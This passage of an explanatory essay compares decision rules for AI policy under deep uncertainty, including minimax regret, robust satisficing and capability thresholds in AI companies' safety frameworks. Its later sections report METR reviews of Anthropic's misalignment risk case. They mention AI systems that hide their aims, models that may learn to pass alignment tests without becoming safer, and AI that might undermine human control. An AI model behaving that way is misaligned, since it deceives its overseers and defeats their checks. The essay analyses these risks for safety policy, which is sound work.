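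Hill has defended a rule that would increase this influence. Under this rule, people use a wider range of probabilities when more is at stake, because an important decision should rest only on beliefs they hold with great confidence. Someone choosing a restaurant could use a best guess, while a government facing possible extinction would have to consider probabilities it finds rather implausible. That seems sensible, but it gives the top of the range the most influence in the cases where people disagree most about where it should be.

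Minimax regret also has a flaw, which is that removing an option the government has already rejected can change its choice between the other two. If the range is 0.1 to 5.3 percent, the maximum regret is about 8.3 for safeguards and 9.0 for a pause, so the rule favours safeguards. If the government then makes proceeding without safeguards illegal, the maximum regret of a pause falls to 7.7, because the best remaining policy at 0.1 percent scores less than proceeding did. The rule now favours a pause.

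If better safeguards cut the loss from 300 to 20, their expected value is positive even at a probability of 25 percent, and they rank above a pause under all the rules. Research that improved safeguards this much could settle the decision even if nobody's P(doom) changed.

### Good enough in many futures

Engineers and planners who work on water supplies, energy and climate policy often face what they call deep uncertainty. They can list several plausible futures but can't say which is more likely, or they know only that they don't know what could happen. Many of them have stopped looking for the best policy and instead seek one that does acceptably well in most of those futures. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this robust satisficing. A person first decides what result would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest range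 of circumstances.

*Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad (2022), examines one version, which researchers at RAND developed around the turn of the millennium. It illustrates the method with David Robalino and Robert Lempert's analysis of when governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. Robalino and Lempert built a simulated economy, restricted its uncertain quantities to plausible ranges and selected 1,611 combinations of values to represent the possible futures. After identifying the five quantities that mattered most, they measured each policy's regret across the futures. They found that adding subsidies could beat a tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technologies became cheaper with scale or people learned about them by using them. Finally, they searched for futures in which this advice would fail.

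Searching for failures can also lead to better options. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes how planners of a flood wall could use the first results to design new walls, revise the list of futures and repeat the analysis. For AI, a similar exercise might replace the indefinite pause in the invented example with one that ends once safeguards pass a particular test.

In the example, the policy that robust satisficing favors depends on what counts as good enough. If an expected value of 0 is enough, a pause qualifies across the whole range of probabilities, safeguards qualify only below 2.6 percent, and proceeding qualifies only below 1 percent. If the government requires at least 5, a pause never qualifies, safeguards qualify below about 1 percent, and proceeding qualifies below about 0.5 percent. Safeguards are then the most robust policy, although they fall short in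 most of the range.

Mogensen and Thorstad see a reason to prefer robustness to the worst-case rule. Suppose two tax policies do about equally well if markets work perfectly and about equally badly if markets fail completely, but one does much better in moderate cases. That policy seems the better choice, yet the worst-case rule would favour the other if it did even slightly better when markets fail completely. They object similarly to relying on a single best guess, since a policy that looks ideal at that figure may be disastrous at another that the evidence also allows. In the invented example, a government with a best guess of 0.2 percent would proceed and expect a score of about 8, but if the right figure were 25 percent, the expected score would be −242.5.

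Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that measuring robustness reintroduces probabilities. Saying that one policy succeeds in more futures than another requires a way to measure sets of futures, and this measure can work just like a probability. Suppose one policy is good enough when p is between 0.1 and 1 percent, and another when p is between 10 and 25 percent. On an ordinary scale, the first covers 4 percent of the range from 0.1 to 25 percent and the second covers 60 percent. On a logarithmic scale, which treats the step from 0.1 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 10, the first covers 42 percent and the second 17 percent. Which policy is more robust therefore depends on the scale. Mogensen and Thorstad think defenders may be able to answer this worry, but in a case like this one, defenders would still have to justify the scale.

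Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust satisficing lacks the record of successful tests that supports Gigerenzer's heuristics, though it sounds like one of them. The tools for robust decisions are recent, and their effects on long-term policy will take decades to appear. Studies have so far looked at how decision-makers use and regard these tools. Failures of traditional planning do not show that robust satisficing is better. They conclude that the case for it must rest mainly on whether the principle seems reasonable in itself. The same is true of the worst-case rule and minimax regret.

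### When precaution is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has argued that guarding against the worst case is usually a terrible way to regulate. It can lead governments to spend enormous sums on remote dangers and give up large benefits. In *Maximin* (2020), he accepted that this approach may still make sense if the worst outcome is catastrophic and regulators cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. The difficult cases, he wrote, are those where removing the danger would be very costly or sacrifice very large gains. In later work, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, he argued that regulators must allow for Knightian uncertainty because some of it will always remain.

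AI may well be one of Sunstein's difficult cases. In the invented example, a pause scores zero whether AI is safe or dangerous, but a real pause by careful developers could let a less careful one take the lead. Suppose that this would give a pause a score of −400 if AI is dangerous. At a 25 percent probability of danger, its expected value would be −100, compared with −69 for safeguards, and both the worst-case rule and minimax regret would also favour safeguards.

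The benefits of AI are uncertain too. If safe AI would end most diseases, scoring it at 10 is too low. Suppose it scores 1,000 without safeguards and 800 with them, and the other scores in the original table stay the same. The worst-case rule then favours safeguards, because at a 25 percent risk of catastrophe their expected value is 525, against 500 for proceeding. Minimax regret favours proceeding, because using safeguards when the risk is only 0.1 percent would give up almost 200 in expected value. Someone who starts from Bostrom's comparison of AI with surgery for a fatal condition may find these scores more realistic than the original ones.

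Sunstein had earlier objected to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which tell governments to avoid any activity that might cause serious harm. Since regulation may also cause serious harm, such a principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. In practice, people apply it to the dangers they happen to notice. The pause looks safe to someone who fears a rogue AI but may look risky to someone who fears falling behind a rival country.

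Ambiguity aversion does not consistently favour work to prevent catastrophe. Suppose a donor can fund either AI safety research or a charity that reliably does 1 unit of good, and that humanity's survival is worth 100 units. If the research would certainly prevent extinction but might be unnecessary, funding it guarantees 100 units, while funding the charity might leave only 1, so the worst-case rule favours the research. If extinction is certain without the research, but the research might fail, funding the charity guarantees 1 unit, while funding the research might achieve nothing, so the rule favours the charity. Real safety research might be unnecessary and might also fail, so the donor has to judge which is more likely, the kind of estimate the rule was supposed to avoid.

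These examples show that "be cautious" is not enough to choose a policy, because someone first has to compare the harms of acting with the harms of waiting. They do not show that a pause would be a mistake. Reversibility matters to the comparison because extinction is permanent, while a government can end a pause that proves unnecessary, although it cannot recover the lives that earlier medical advances would have saved.

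### Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

Leading AI developers have adopted simpler rules. Their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and specify what the company must do if a model acquires one. It might have to improve security, restrict access or stop development. The policy analyst Holden Karnofsky calls these promises "if-then commitments". Like the decision tree for patients with suspected heart disease, they reduce a complicated judgement to a few questions, and the company can apply them without knowing anyone's P(doom).

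One of these triggers took effect in August 2026. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a model that reaches its "critical" level. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after internal tests showed that it had crossed this level in cybersecurity. Thezvi's *AI #181* noted that the model was still on track for a wide release. The threshold led OpenAI to change its plans even though people still disagreed about the probability of catastrophe. This doesn't show that the threshold was set at the right level or that the response was sufficient.

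Justifying a threshold involves probabilities again. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is acceptable. It finds risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

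Suppose, for example, that a government will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model helps someone carry out a deadly biological attack. It estimates that 20 people a year would try, and that 1 percent of them would succeed if the model helped them fully. The safeguards must then stop all but 1 in 200 attempts:

20 × 0.01 × 1/200 = 0.001

If only two people a year would try, safeguards that let through 1 attempt in 20 would be enough. How strong the safeguards need to be therefore depends on a guess about how many people would try to carry out an attack. But this guess is easier to investigate than P(doom), and researchers can measure some of the other quantities, for instance by asking volunteers to try to get past the safeguards. The method works less well for loss of control, because nobody knows how to count the attempts of an AI system that hides its aims.

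The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers for each serious risk based on what their models can do, and they may add estimates of the risk itself. They must also explain why they consider a level of risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments. The code thus leaves companies much of the decision about how much risk is acceptable, although Koessler and colleagues thought regulators could make that decision most legitimately.

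The safety margin has to cover progress between tests as well as measurement errors. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, it more than triples in six months. A company that tests its models twice a year would need to act when they reach about a third of the task length it considers dangerous.

Anthropic has tried to go beyond thresholds by arguing publicly that the overall risk from its models is acceptable. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the argument about misaligned models into eight main claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". Critics can dispute individual steps, as they can with Carlsmith's, but they cannot multiply words like "low" together to get the overall risk.

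In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

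Their reasoning supports using capability thresholds for now. If weak capabilities are the main protection, companies need to notice when that protection disappears. It also means the reassurance is temporary. Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a company would need good evidence about the models' aims or its own safeguards, and Jurkovic and colleagues found that evidence much weaker.

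It can be hard to tell that a model has crossed a threshold, even with good access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, covers the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR's reviewers saw extensive private data and agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Anthropic had also revised that threshold since its previous report. Revising a rule can be sensible as people learn more, but a threshold does not really bind a company that can move it when a model gets close.

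Better measurement would help, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training has made the models safer or just taught them to pass. A simple rule that triggers action when a condition is met does not solve this problem, because someone has to decide whether the condition holds.

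Companies therefore need a rule for when they cannot tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make dangerous weapons. Anthropic assumed the worst when its measurements were inconclusive, which was fairly cheap because the response was tighter security rather than a halt. If the required response were a long pause, the same policy would cost a company far more and give it a strong motive to conclude that its model was still below the threshold.
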